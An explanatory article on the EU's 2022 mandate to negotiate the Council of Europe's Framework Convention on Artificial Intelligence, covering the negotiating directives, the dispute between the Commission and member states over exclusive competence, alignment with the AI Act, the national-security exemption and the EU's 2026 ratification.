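# The EU's 2022 mandate to negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention

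## What the Council of the EU authorised in November 2022

On 21 November 2022 the governments of the EU's member states authorised the European Commission to negotiate a treaty on artificial intelligence on the EU's behalf. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, was then drafting the treaty, which became the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention). Its full title adds the words "and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law". Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, describes the Convention as the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe adopted the Convention in May 2024, and the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026.

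The mandate consists of a decision of three articles, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022), and a list of negotiating directives. The directives set out what the Commission should try to obtain and how it should keep the member states informed.

### The three institutions

The Council of the EU represents the governments of the 27 member states. It passes most EU laws jointly with the European Parliament, and it decides whether the EU negotiates, signs and joins a treaty. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and, in most fields, negotiates with other countries once the Council of the EU has given permission.

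The Council of Europe is not part of the EU. It was founded in 1949, is based in Strasbourg and has 46 member states. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* lists the UK, Ukraine, Albania, Norway and Georgia among the members outside the EU. The Council's best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights. Hoxtell also points to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime and Convention 108+ on data protection, both of which gained influence well beyond Europe.

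All 27 EU member states also belong to the Council of Europe, so each had its own seat in the AI negotiations, regardless of what the Commission did on the Union's behalf.

### The CAI and the zero draft

Work on the treaty began three years before the mandate. According to the European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), the Council of Europe's governing body, the Committee of Ministers, set up a temporary committee in September 2019 to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. That committee finished in December 2021 with a list of possible elements, including a ban on AI applications that pose "unacceptable" risks. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), first met on 4–6 April 2022. The CAI had until 15 November 2023 to produce a draft treaty and until the end of its term in 2024 to finalise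 it.

Only the Council of Europe's 46 member states could vote in the CAI, so the EU had no vote of its own, although its member states held 27 of the 46. Others could attend. ICC Sweden's *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2022), a business group's report from the September 2022 session, lists the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Mexico and the Holy See as observers, along with companies, researchers and civil society. It lists the EU among the international organisations, with the UN and the OECD.

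On 30 June 2022 the Committee of Ministers told the CAI to work quickly on a legally binding text, either a convention or a framework convention. A framework convention sets out general principles and leaves the detail to national law or later agreements. The text was to apply across all sectors, focus on "general common principles", encourage innovation and be open to countries outside the Council of Europe. The CAI also had to take account of other legal frameworks, including those still under development, as the EU's own AI bill was at the time.

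The CAI's chair proposed a first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which bears the same date. Its 28 articles apply to the design, development and application of AI systems by public or private actors, and exclude systems for national defence. Some duties apply to every AI system regardless of risk. For example, states would have to provide for legal liability and appropriate oversight, and people would have a right to know they were dealing with a machine. Where an AI system took or substantially informed a decision affecting someone's rights, that person could ask for human review.

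Public authorities would also need a proper legal basis for using a system and a prior check that its use was necessary and proportionate. For systems posing "significant" risk, states would oblige providers and users to take preventive measures and keep records. For "unacceptable" risk, states would have to make a moratorium or ban possible as a last resort. The draft also prohibits a few practices outright, including the use of biometrics by public authorities to identify people or infer their emotions, and certain forms of social scoring that determine access to essential services.

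Much of this depended on a method for sorting AI systems by risk, but that method did not exist yet, and the appendix reserved for it contains only the words "Under development".

The draft was a restricted document, and Digital Watch's *Council of Europe’s Committee on AI advances its work on international instrument* noted in September 2022 that the public could not read it. The civil-liberties group Statewatch later put it online in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, together with comments from governments, companies and campaigners.

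### How the EU makes a treaty

Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the EU's two founding treaties, sets out how the EU negotiates and enters into international agreements. The Commission first recommends opening negotiations. The Council of the EU then decides whether to authorise them and names the negotiator. It may also give the negotiator directives and appoint a special committee, which the negotiator must consult during the talks. Once the parties have agreed on a text, the Council of the EU adopts a decision on signature. Signature expresses support for the text but does not yet bind the EU. If the treaty covers a field where the European Parliament shares in making laws, Parliament must then give its consent. It can accept or refuse the text but not amend it. Finally, the Council of the EU adopts a decision to conclude the treaty, which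 commits the EU to it and is the equivalent of ratification by a state.

The AI treaty went through all of these steps. The Council of the EU authorised signature in August 2024 in its *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2024), and the Union signed in Vilnius on 5 September, according to the European Commission (2025). The text for the final step, the Council's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025), existed by July 2025. Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to Digital Watch's *EU approves signature of global AI framework*.

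The mandate belongs to the second step, authorisation. The Commission made its recommendation on 18 August 2022, and a working party of national officials discussed it on 8 September. The Czech government, which held the rotating Presidency of the Council of the EU, collected written comments and redrafted the text. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy authority, welcomed the general aim of a binding treaty in its opinion of 13 October. The working party finished its work on 27 October.

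The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), a note to the member states' ambassadors, then proposed adopting the decision as an "A" item, which ministers approve without debate. Such items can go to whichever ministers meet next. Telecommunications ministers were not due to meet until 5 December, so Zdeněk Nekula, the Czech agriculture minister, signed the decision of 21 November.

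The European Parliament had no part in authorising the negotiations. Article 218(10) entitles it to information at every stage, and the note to the ambassadors provides for only that. Its real power was the consent vote, which came after the negotiations had ended.

Hoxtell reports, based on interviews with people familiar with the talks, that Commission officials deliberately slowed the CAI's work in Strasbourg until they had their mandate, and that serious negotiation therefore began only in spring 2023. The meeting dates fit this account. In August 2022 the Commission expected the CAI to discuss the zero draft in September and again on 23–25 November, but after the September session both ICC Sweden and Digital Watch gave January 2023 as the date of the next meeting.

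### The decision's three articles

In Article 1, the Council of the EU authorised the Commission to open negotiations on matters within the EU's "exclusive competence", where only the EU, not its member states, may conclude a treaty. The Commission had asked for an authorisation without that limit and opposed the limit in writing. The same article requires the Commission to negotiate on the basis of the directives and allows the Council of the EU to revise them as the talks develop.

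Article 2, on supervision, names the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society as the special committee. The same group of national officials was working on the EU's AI bill. The Commission must report to the working party and consult it regularly, and must report to the Council of the EU on request, in writing if need be. Where a subject falls partly under EU powers and partly under national ones, the Commission and the member states must cooperate closely so that the Union presents a united front.

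Article 3 addresses the decision to the Commission, and under EU law a decision with a named addressee binds only that addressee. The member states kept their seats in the CAI, and the preamble expressly preserves their right to take part in the negotiations and to join the treaty themselves. But it also cites their duty of sincere cooperation, the obligation of EU states and institutions to assist one another, and calls on them to support the Union's negotiator.

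### The negotiating directives

The EU's Official Journal published the decision's three articles on 2 December 2022 without the directives. The wording of the directives given here comes from an earlier text, the Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), which the Czech Presidency circulated on 7 October. The final wording may differ, since the Presidency produced a second compromise text on 25 October. The 7 October draft offered two versions, Options A and B. The adopted decision follows Option A in its recital on national security and its clause on cooperation, so the adopted directives probably do too.

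The draft contains 30 directives in five groups. The first four groups, 24 directives in all, come with modest changes from the European Commission's *Annex to the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2022). Each of these four groups opens with the statement that the Union "should aim to achieve" the results listed. The Commission therefore had to pursue these results, but the wording did not make them conditions for signing, so the Council of the EU could still accept a treaty that fell short of them.

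The directives on process (1–4) call for open and transparent talks on a realistic timetable, with "meaningful participation" for civil society, companies, academics and standards bodies. However, Statewatch wrote during the drafting that the United States had got civil society organisations excluded from the process.

Under the general objectives (5–10), the EU was to seek a treaty compatible with EU law, including the future AI Act, and with the Council of Europe's existing human-rights and data-protection treaties. The treaty should give human rights a high level of protection while fostering innovation. It should also respect the EU's trade commitments and avoid unjustified trade restrictions.

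The largest group (11–21) concerns the treaty's substance. The rules should be proportionate to risk and apply to both public and private entities, and parties should remain free to protect people more strongly than the treaty requires. Several of the other aims closely resemble parts of the AI bill: checks before and after a system comes into use, competent supervisory authorities, and "regulatory sandboxes", in which developers test systems under official supervision. The treaty should also oblige its parties to support small and medium-sized businesses, and should respect the confidentiality of criminal investigations.

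Directives 22–24 deal with how the treaty would function. The Commission was to obtain a disconnection clause, which lets EU states go on applying EU law among themselves in matters that the treaty covers. It was also to obtain suitable final provisions, for instance on dispute settlement, and the right for the EU itself to become a party. These were the easiest directives to fulfil, because the Council of Europe's zero draft already included a clause on EU law and a right for the EU to sign, which the Commission mainly had to keep in the text.

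The Council of the EU added the last group, on procedure (25–30), to the Commission's original proposal. The Commission must share the timetable and the issues for negotiation as early as possible. The working party, or the telecommunications attachés from the member states' missions in Brussels, must meet before each negotiating session to give guidance, and the Commission must report to them afterwards, including in writing. These additions gave national governments much closer control over the negotiator.

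### The AI Act in November 2022

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was still a bill. The Commission had proposed it on 21 April 2021, but Parliament and the Council of the EU still had to agree on it. Agence Europe reported that the Council of the EU had settled its position on 18 November 2022, three days before the mandate, with exemptions for military, defence and national-security uses. Parliament had not yet adopted a position. The Act passed in June 2024, a month after the Council of Europe adopted the Convention.

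The mandate left three questions open. The first was who would speak for the EU, since the Commission's authority covered only exclusive competence and the 27 member governments also took part, with their own votes. The second was what consistency with the AI Act required when the Act's final text did not yet exist. The third was whether the treaty would bind companies. The EU's negotiating directives and the zero draft both included them, but Hoxtell recounts that the United States wanted a treaty on public uses of AI only.

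## Whether the EU alone may negotiate and join the treaty

The mandate's limit to "exclusive competence" comes from Article 3(2) TFEU. The relevant part of that article gives the Union the sole right to conclude an international agreement that "may affect common rules or alter their scope". Common rules are laws that the EU has adopted for all its member states. If the clause covers a whole treaty, only the EU can join it, but if it covers only part, the usual result is a mixed agreement, which the Union and its member states both join because each holds part of the competence. How much of the AI treaty the clause covered would therefore decide whether the 27 member states became parties in their own right.

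### The Commission's argument

In its August 2022 recommendation, the European Commission argued that an agreement may affect common rules when EU law overlaps with the agreement's subject or covers it to a large extent. EU law already applied to AI systems through safety rules for machinery, toys, cars and medical devices, rules for services such as consumer credit, and laws on data protection and discrimination, though little of it concerned AI specifically. The AI bill would add rules on AI itself, and the Commission saw a "very significant overlap" between the bill and the zero draft of the treaty. If the Commission is right, joining the treaty could affect EU rules, so only the Union may join.

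The Commission was more cautious in its conclusion than in its premises. It concluded that the Union "should have a competence to negotiate", without calling that competence exclusive, and asked for authorisation to negotiate the whole treaty.

### The case law

The test comes from a dispute over drivers' working hours. In 1962 five of the six countries then in the European Community, the EU's predecessor, signed a European agreement, known as ERTA, on vehicle crews in international road transport. Too few countries ratified it, and talks on a new version began in 1967. In March 1969 the Community adopted its own regulation on drivers' hours. A year later the six governments coordinated their position in the Community's Council and completed the negotiations themselves. The Commission took the Council to court.

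In Case 22/70, the Court of Justice (1971), the EU's highest court, held that once the Community has laid down common rules, its members may no longer, "individually or even collectively", make commitments to other countries that affect those rules or alter their scope. Article 3(2) repeats the Court's wording about affecting common rules or altering their scope.

The closest precedent, Case C-114/12, also concerned a Council of Europe treaty, on broadcasters' rights over their broadcasts. In December 2011 the Council of the EU and the member governments jointly authorised the Commission to negotiate, but only on matters within the Union's competence on which the EU had already adopted rules. On matters within national competence, the government holding the Presidency would speak for the member states, and if they could not agree on a position, each could speak and vote for itself. The Commission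 asked the Court to annul the decision. Parliament supported the Commission, while the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and the United Kingdom supported the Council of the EU.

The governments argued that the broadcasting treaty might go beyond EU law by giving broadcasters rights over showings in public places with free entry, protecting signals before transmission, or requiring criminal penalties. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected these arguments in *European Commission v Council of European Union* (2014) and held that the negotiations fell within the EU's exclusive competence. It reasoned that a treaty need not cover exactly the same ground as EU rules or conflict with them. It is enough that the treaty falls within an area those rules already largely cover.

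This test favours the Commission. Wolters Kluwer's legal blog post *It takes one to tango?* describes it as an emphasis on "hypotheticals", under which the mere possibility of an effect on EU law excludes the member states. But the judgment also requires that the analysis compare the planned treaty with EU law "in force", and that whoever claims exclusive competence prove it.

The facts also favored the Commission more in the broadcasting case. Five EU directives dealt with broadcasters' rights, and both sides agreed that EU rules covered most of the substantive items on the Council of Europe's list. In 2022 the EU had no comparable body of law on AI.

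A year earlier, the Commission had won another case about a European convention that protects services such as pay television. That judgment helps less here because, as EU Law Radar notes, the Court relied on the EU's exclusive power over trade policy.

### An unfinished law and a reserved power

The obvious objection in 2022 was that the AI Act was still a bill and so not yet a common rule. The Commission answered that the analysis must also take account of future EU law, so far as it is foreseeable, and cited several rulings, including the Court's Opinion 1/03 and the broadcasting judgment. The broadcasting judgment supports this only indirectly. The paragraph that the Commission cited refers back to Opinion 1/03, but it concerns areas that common rules "already" largely cover. Four paragraphs later, the judgment requires the analysis to look at the law in force.

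In November 2022, the case for exclusive competence was arguable but far from proven. It was foreseeable that the EU would regulate AI, but Parliament had not yet taken a position on the bill, and the final rules could still change considerably. This objection became much weaker when the AI Act passed in June 2024, before the Council of the EU had to decide who could sign the treaty.

National security raised a harder problem. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, the EU's other founding treaty, leaves national security to each member state alone. The zero draft excluded national defence but not national security, so it could have applied to AI used by intelligence services. The broadcasting judgment does not settle this point, because the governments' extra topics in that case extended a field that the EU already regulated, not one reserved to its members. The governments therefore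 had a good argument for a mixed agreement, and their best one, as long as the AI treaty covered national security.

### Options A and B

On 7 October 2022, the Czech Presidency of the Council of the European Union circulated two drafts that offered governments a choice between these outcomes. Both limited the Commission to exclusive competence and named Article 114 TFEU, the EU's power to harmonise laws for the single market, as a legal basis. They differed in three places. The table compares the two drafts with the decision that ministers adopted in November.

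| Provision | Option A | Option B | Adopted decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recital on national security | It "should remain the sole responsibility of each Member State" | No such statement | It "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State" |
| Directive 12, on the AI bill | The treaty should be consistent with the bill's aims and provisions | The same, "including as regards the scope" | Directives not published |
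| Cooperation clause | Close cooperation where competence is partly the Union's and partly national | Member states "shall support the Commission"; no mention of divided competence | Same wording as Option A |

The three differences are connected. Under Option B, the EU would have tried to give the treaty the same scope as the AI Act. The Presidency explained that this meant excluding national security from the treaty, and the decision would then not have needed to mention national competence. Under Option A, the EU would not have tried to align the two scopes, so the decision had to acknowledge that part of the subject belonged to the member states.

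The Presidency's premise was unsettled, because the Commission's 2021 bill excluded only military systems. The Presidency was probably thinking of the governments' version, which their ambassadors approved in November and which also excluded national security.

The governments chose Option A's wording on both points visible in the published decision. They also strengthened the recital by changing "should remain" to "remains". They kept Option B's duty to support the Commission only in a weaker form, as a recital saying that member states "should" support the Union's negotiator.

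Yet the adopted preamble also repeats the Commission's reasoning almost word for word. In it, the Council of the European Union accepts that the treaty overlaps "to a large extent" with the AI bill and may affect existing and foreseeable EU rules. The Commission could therefore cite this overlap to support its position, while the governments could cite the same decision's clause on divided competence.

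### The Commission's protest

The Commission set out its objections in a formal statement, which the Council of the European Union circulated on 16 November 2022, five days before it adopted the decision. The Commission welcomed the decision but called two parts of it "legally incorrect" and disputed two more.

One of these was the reference to Article 114. The Commission argued that authorising talks requires only that the Union has some power to act, without specifying which one. The other negotiating parties were free to widen or narrow the treaty, so nobody could identify the correct legal basis until the text was known. This quarrel seems to have been mostly about timing, because the Commission itself proposed Article 114 once the treaty was finished. The decisions to sign and to conclude the treaty both rest on that article.

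The limit to exclusive competence mattered more. The EU also shares some powers with its member states, and it can negotiate treaties in those fields as well. The Commission warned that the limit could weaken the EU's position if the talks moved into areas of shared power. But it also argued that the limit might make no difference, because the zero draft suggested that the whole treaty fell within exclusive competence. The limit's effect depended on how much of the treaty did fall within exclusive competence. The two institutions disagreed about this, and the decision did not list the matters it covered.

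The Commission also objected to the provision allowing the Council of the EU to revise the negotiating directives, arguing that any revision required a proposal from the Commission. It replied to the clause on divided competence that the entire treaty seemed to fall within the Union's powers and not within the exclusive powers of the member states. It did not mention national security, the governments' strongest counterexample. It ended by reserving all its rights.

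### The dispute over signature

The issue came up again after the Council of Europe adopted the Convention. In its *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signing* (26 June 2024), the European Commission asked for an "EU only" agreement. Its case was stronger than in 2022 because the AI Act had passed and the Convention, like the Act, excluded national security. The Commission argued that the two texts now covered the same actors and subject matter, so only the Union should become a party.

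Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU’s signature of world’s first AI treaty faces delay amid deadlock*, reported on 8 July that many member states still disagreed with the Commission over who had the competence to sign. Most governments doubted that the EU could settle the matter in time for the signing ceremony in early September.

The Council of the European Union kept the Commission's conclusion that the EU alone may join the Convention, but softened the reasoning by saying that the Convention and the AI Act coincide only "to a large extent". Under the broadcasting judgment, that much overlap is enough. The Council also added several recitals to protect the governments' influence. According to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2024), the vote closed on the evening of 28 August, eight days before the Convention opened for signature, with 24 governments in favour and three abstaining.

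Portugal attached a statement that competence over the subject was still shared, especially where the AI Act did not apply. It also pointed out that national security activities were not fully excluded, because under the Convention they are still expected to respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. This is the best remaining argument against exclusive competence, but it concerns a narrow part of the treaty, and the case law does not require complete overlap.

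The Commission also objected to Article 2 of the decision, which instructed it to ensure the signing of the Convention. Citing a judgment of April 2024, it argued that arranging signature was already its prerogative, except in foreign and security policy, and that the Council of the EU had no right to regulate it. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, signed for the EU in Vilnius on 5 September.

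Parliament consented by a wide margin on 11 March 2026, as reported in European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The final decision, the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), followed on 21 April. In it, the governments confirmed that the Union has exclusive competence and that "only the Union should become a party". The EU deposited its ratification at a meeting in Chișinău, Moldova, on 15 May.

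### What the governments obtained

The Commission's position on who could join prevailed, but the governments obtained several assurances about how the EU would behave as a party. Most of these concern the Conference of the Parties, where the Convention's parties will meet. The Conference can consider amendments to the treaty and recommend how to interpret it.

The most important assurance in the decision is that the EU will seek 27 votes when the parties negotiate the Conference's rules of procedure. As a single party, it might otherwise have only one, whereas its members would have had 27 if they had joined separately. If the EU succeeds, the Commission will cast the votes, but it should coordinate closely with the member states, and the Council of the EU should take part in forming every position.

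The parties must adopt the rules by consensus, so the EU is far from certain to get 27 votes in the Conference. The other parties have reason to hesitate, because if all 20 of the other signatories ratified and had one vote each, the EU would hold a majority, with 27 of the 47 votes.

If the EU fails to obtain 27 votes, the Commission "should propose" that the Union empower the member states to accede alongside it. They would be acting with the Union's permission, under Article 2(1) TFEU, which allows the Union to let them act in a field of exclusive competence. Because they would not be exercising a power of their own, the Convention would not become a mixed agreement in the usual sense.

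This may not bind the Commission firmly. In its August 2024 statement, it promised to strive for the 27 votes, but said it would "consider other appropriate courses of action" if it failed. It also insisted on its freedom to decide what to propose. France read the same recital as requiring a proposal for accession if the negotiations on votes failed, and warned that it would otherwise consider "all appropriate steps". The Commission and France therefore disagree about what was agreed, and the dispute will reopen if those negotiations fail.

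The other assurances are smaller. The Commission will invite each member state to send one representative to the Conference as part of the EU delegation. It should take no position there on national security. The EU should assess the division of competence case by case for amendments to the Convention and for future treaties, including others on AI. This last recital is meant to stop the Commission from using the Convention as a general precedent for treaties that only the EU may join.

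These assurances are all in the preamble. A recital helps to interpret a decision but does not by itself create a legal duty, so the governments' protection depends largely on their later votes. Under Article 218(9) TFEU, the Council of the EU must approve the Union's position before the Conference adopts any act with legal effects, including its rules of procedure.

### Who must ratify before the treaty takes effect

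The decision that only the EU should join also made it harder for the Convention to enter into force. Eunews reported when the treaty opened for signature that it would take effect three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe.

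If the 27 EU states stay out, the three required Council of Europe members must come from the other 19. As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including 15 of those 19. The United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine were among the 15. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye had not signed. The other six signatories were Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States, Uruguay and the EU, which was the only signatory to have ratified.

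The Convention therefore needed four ratifications besides the EU's, at least three of them from Council of Europe members outside the EU. Under a mixed agreement, the EU and any four of its member states could have brought it into force on their own.

The accession fallback does not avoid this problem. It applies only if the EU fails to obtain its 27 votes, and the parties have until a year after the Convention enters into force to adopt the rules that will decide whether it gets them. On that timetable, the member states could join only after other countries had brought the treaty into force.

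## Keeping the treaty consistent with the AI Act

The overlap between the treaty and the AI Act helped the EU to claim exclusive competence, but it also meant that if the two texts required different things, the EU would have to break the treaty or change its own law. The negotiating directives therefore asked the Commission to keep the treaty consistent with the Act. Consistency could mean that the treaty does not contradict the Act, that the two have the same scope, or that complying with the Act is enough to comply with the treaty.

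### What the directives asked for

Most of the relevant directives are meant only to prevent contradictions. Directives 5 and 11 call for a treaty compatible with EU law in general, and directives 6 and 12 for one compatible with the AI bill. The European Commission's August 2022 version of directive 12 called for the treaty to be "fully compatible" with the bill's provisions. The Council of the European Union's October draft also covered the bill's aims, changing the wording to "fully consistent with the objectives and the provisions".

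The demand for consistency was modest, because directive 13 would let every party protect people more strongly than the treaty requires. The AI Act could therefore be stricter than the treaty without violating it. The two could conflict only if the treaty went further than the Act, for instance by banning a practice that the Act allows.

Option B was more ambitious. It asked for the treaty to have the same scope as the AI Act, which would keep national security out of the treaty. The governments seem to have passed over this option, but the final treaty leaves national security out anyway.

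No directive says that complying with the AI Act should be enough to comply with the treaty. But Hoxtell reports, citing three interviews, that EU officials knew it would be and that this guided their entire approach to the talks. This also explains why they could accept a looser, vaguer treaty, which would not weaken the EU's own rules and might attract more countries.

The disconnection clause in directive 22 covers only EU states' dealings with one another and does not release them from the treaty in their dealings with anyone else. Article 27 of the Convention contains such a clause for parties that are EU members. The Union has joined but its member states have not, so the clause has little practical effect for now. It would matter if the member states later joined because the EU had failed to obtain its 27 votes.

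### The delay of autumn 2022

The Commission had to align the treaty with a bill that was still changing. At the CAI's second plenary, on 21–23 September 2022, it asked for more time to do so. Global Partners Digital's *Why the EU should reconsider its stance* (2022), a commentary by a human-rights group that observed the talks, describes the request as unexpected. The request stopped EU governments from negotiating individually until the Commission had a mandate. The CAI's next meeting was postponed by seven weeks, to 11 January.

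According to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022), the committee still held a preliminary reading of the preamble and first four chapters of the zero draft in September. It also set up a drafting group open only to potential parties.

Eight organisations protested in a joint statement, AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society responds to the Council of Europe Treaty on AI*, arguing that the two texts served different purposes and that aligning them would diminish the Council of Europe's role. They said the ministries working on the AI Act dealt mainly with the internal market, while those in the CAI were responsible for fundamental rights. The September attendance list only partly supports this. Germany, Denmark and Portugal sent officials from their justice ministries, but Austria, Bulgaria and Ireland sent officials from ministries for the economy, innovation or enterprise.

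The organisations' stronger argument was that countries outside the EU, which make up almost half of the Council of Europe's members, would have to wait for a treaty because of a law that would not apply to them. In their statement, the organisations also objected to an EU proposal to start with less important provisions, such as the preamble. They most feared that the Commission would be unable to negotiate until the EU had finished the AI Act.

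The European Commission's blog post *Negotiations for an international convention on AI proceed* (2023) says that the treaty and the AI Act had to be consistent because the Act would implement the treaty within the Union if the EU joined. This doesn't explain why the treaty should adapt to the Act, since both were drafts in autumn 2022 and the EU could also have changed its bill to fit the treaty.

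Hoxtell's finding that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks rests on two interviews. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) partly supports it, citing the site's October 2022 report that the Commission had managed to "buy some time". Some delay was also hard to avoid for legal reasons, whatever the officials' motives. If the Commission was right about exclusive competence, the member states could not negotiate on their own, and the Commission could not negotiate without a mandate.

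The Commission obtained its mandate in November and started negotiating while the Act was still a bill, so the organisations' worst fear did not come true. But on 1–3 February 2023 the CAI discussed the preamble, the final clauses and the follow-up mechanism, which was close to the order the organisations had opposed. The committee completed its first reading of the whole text at its session of 31 May to 2 June, according to *Council of Europe Committee on AI completes a first reading*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

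By June 2023 the EU had the timetable it wanted. Euractiv reported that month that the CAI had cancelled the September session at which it was due to endorse the final text, and that the treaty's schedule was now "fully aligned" with the AI Act's. The CAI approved the treaty at its session of 11 to 14 March 2024, and the European Parliament voted for the AI Act on 13 March. The seven weeks lost in 2022 cannot fully explain this alignment, because the original deadline for a draft was November 2023 and several disputes, especially the one over companies, were still open that summer.

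### National security

The United States wanted the treaty to cover national security but not companies. Hoxtell gives two reasons for including national security. The treaty would be open to any government, and American officials thought that countries such as China would not accept binding rules on security uses, so such rules would keep them out. The officials also hoped to establish a norm that states that respect human rights do not make exceptions for national security.

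The EU's reasons for keeping national security out of the treaty had more to do with the division of powers between the EU and its member states than with AI. Member governments believed that only they could regulate national security, and they were making the same argument about the AI Act. Until they had secured an exemption in the Act, the Commission was unsure what it could accept in Strasbourg. Hoxtell reports that the Commission had no mandate to include national security in the treaty, and that the United States eventually accepted that the EU and others would not change their position.

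Neither side's argument is fully convincing. The American plan assumed that governments with poor human-rights records would stay out of a treaty they did not intend to obey, but they might sign it and ignore it. The EU's argument is a good reason for the Union not to regulate national security, but the member states could have accepted rules on national security themselves, as they already have under the European Convention on Human Rights, which applies to their intelligence services. However, the treaty would then probably have become a mixed agreement, which the Commission did not want.

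Critics did obtain a condition in Article 3 of the Convention, which exempts national-security activities on the understanding that they "are conducted in a manner consistent with applicable international law", including human-rights law, and with respect for democratic institutions and processes. Hoxtell credits civil society with this wording. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which consists of national parliamentarians, also sought limits on the exemption, according to *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, an article from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). CAIDP was one of the groups behind the 2022 protest.

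The condition is only a small gain, because it refers to law that already binds the states concerned and does not bring their security services under the Convention's own rules on remedies, risk assessment and oversight. According to Hoxtell, AlgorithmWatch still warned that the exemption could become a blanket cover for abuses.

### How far the contents match

In its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), the European Commission called the finished Convention "fully compatible" with EU law, and with the AI Act in particular. The table compares the main points.

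| Subject | AI Act | Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Mainly providers and users of AI systems | States, which choose how to carry out the treaty |
| Definition of an AI system | Based on the OECD's | Based on the OECD's |
| Risk | Lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses, with detailed duties | Measures that depend on how severe and how likely the harm is |
| Bans | Certain practices are illegal | States assess whether they need bans or moratoria |
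| Transparency | People must know when they are dealing with AI; rules on AI-generated content | The same aims, in general terms |
| Testing | Regulatory sandboxes | A principle of safe innovation, including experiments in controlled environments |
| National security | Excludes systems used exclusively for this purpose | Excludes activities related to protecting it, subject to the human-rights condition |

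The treaty and the AI Act match most clearly in their definition of AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A shared definition prevents a product from counting as AI under one text and as ordinary software under the other. Hoxtell found that companies also pressed for the OECD's wording.

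The principle of safe innovation closely follows directive 18, which aimed to leave room for regulatory sandboxes. The resemblance is weaker on risk. The Convention and the AI Act both call for stricter measures where the danger is greater, but only the AI Act has a high-risk list that a company can check to see whether its product is included and what it must then do. Without such a list, two countries could treat the same system quite differently under the Convention and both claim to comply.

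The Commission's claim is therefore correct, but a treaty this general was unlikely to contradict the Act. In March 2024, as the CAI prepared to approve the text, the EDPS warned that its provisions were so general and "largely declarative" that countries would inevitably apply them differently. It said this undermined legal certainty and the treaty's added value.

### The objection that a market law set the limits

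Before the negotiations began, the EDPS had raised a related concern in its *Opinion 20/2022 on the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2022). It supported the mandate and the aim of consistency with the AI Act, but criticised the Commission's "market-centric approach", noting that the first directive on general objectives and the first on substance both began with single-market law. Because the Council of Europe's task was to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the EDPS wanted the treaty to complement the Act by giving stronger rights to people affected by AI systems.

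Its advice was specific. The treaty should ban AI systems that pose unacceptable risks, a point missing from the Commission's directives. The list of proposed bans included:

- social scoring by public authorities or companies
- automated recognition of people in public spaces, by face, voice, gait or other signals
- sorting people by ethnicity, gender, or political or sexual orientation on the basis of biometrics
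- predicting crimes by profiling individuals
- inferring emotions, except for purposes such as health or research

The EDPS also wanted independent bodies, rather than providers, to check high-risk systems before use. It wanted supervisors to have access to algorithms and source code, and it wanted the treaty to contain a method for assessing risks to fundamental rights, including risks to whole groups.

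The EDPS's proposed ban on recognition in public spaces could have conflicted with the aim of keeping the treaty consistent with the AI Act. The EDPS wanted the ban to apply "in any context", while the AI bill let the police use real-time biometric identification in certain cases. If the treaty had included the ban, the EU would have had to change its bill or stay out of the treaty. More generally, a treaty that complements the Act by going beyond it may require the EU to amend the Act, which the Commission wanted to avoid.

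The Czech Presidency's October draft, written a few days before the opinion, had already moved slightly towards the EDPS's position. Directive 7 began with respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and directive 9 based the treaty on the Council of Europe's standards. But directives 5 and 11 still put single-market law first, and the draft contained no bans.

The final treaty meets some of the EDPS's requests. It has a chapter on remedies, obliges states to assess risks, and requires independent oversight bodies with the necessary powers. But it only requires states to consider bans, and the CAI published its risk assessment method, HUDERIA, separately in November 2024.

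These weaknesses had other causes besides the AI Act. According to Hoxtell, governments generally preferred a flexible treaty that many countries could join, and the United States, Canada, Japan and the UK also pressed for flexibility. But the EU had little reason to resist them, since the Act would protect its own residents anyway. People in countries without such a law had more to lose from a vague treaty.

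### Implementation through the AI Act

The Council of the EU decided in April 2026 that the Union will implement the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law, including laws on data protection, discrimination, online platforms, political advertising and product safety. The EU therefore does not plan a separate law for the treaty. Szczepanski (2026) reports in *Council of Europe AI Convention* that Parliament's committees for the internal market and civil liberties had also treated the Convention and the AI Act as compatible when they recommended joining in January 2026.

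This arrangement assumes that EU law already meets all the Convention's requirements, but the decision cannot guarantee that. A treaty that the EU has joined binds its institutions and member states under Article 216(2) TFEU, and it ranks above ordinary EU legislation. If the AI Act and the other laws fell short, the EU would have to fill the gap. A gap is most likely for systems outside the Act's high-risk list, because most of the Act's detailed duties concern high-risk systems, while the Convention covers any system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. But the Convention's general wording would make a breach hard to prove even for those systems.

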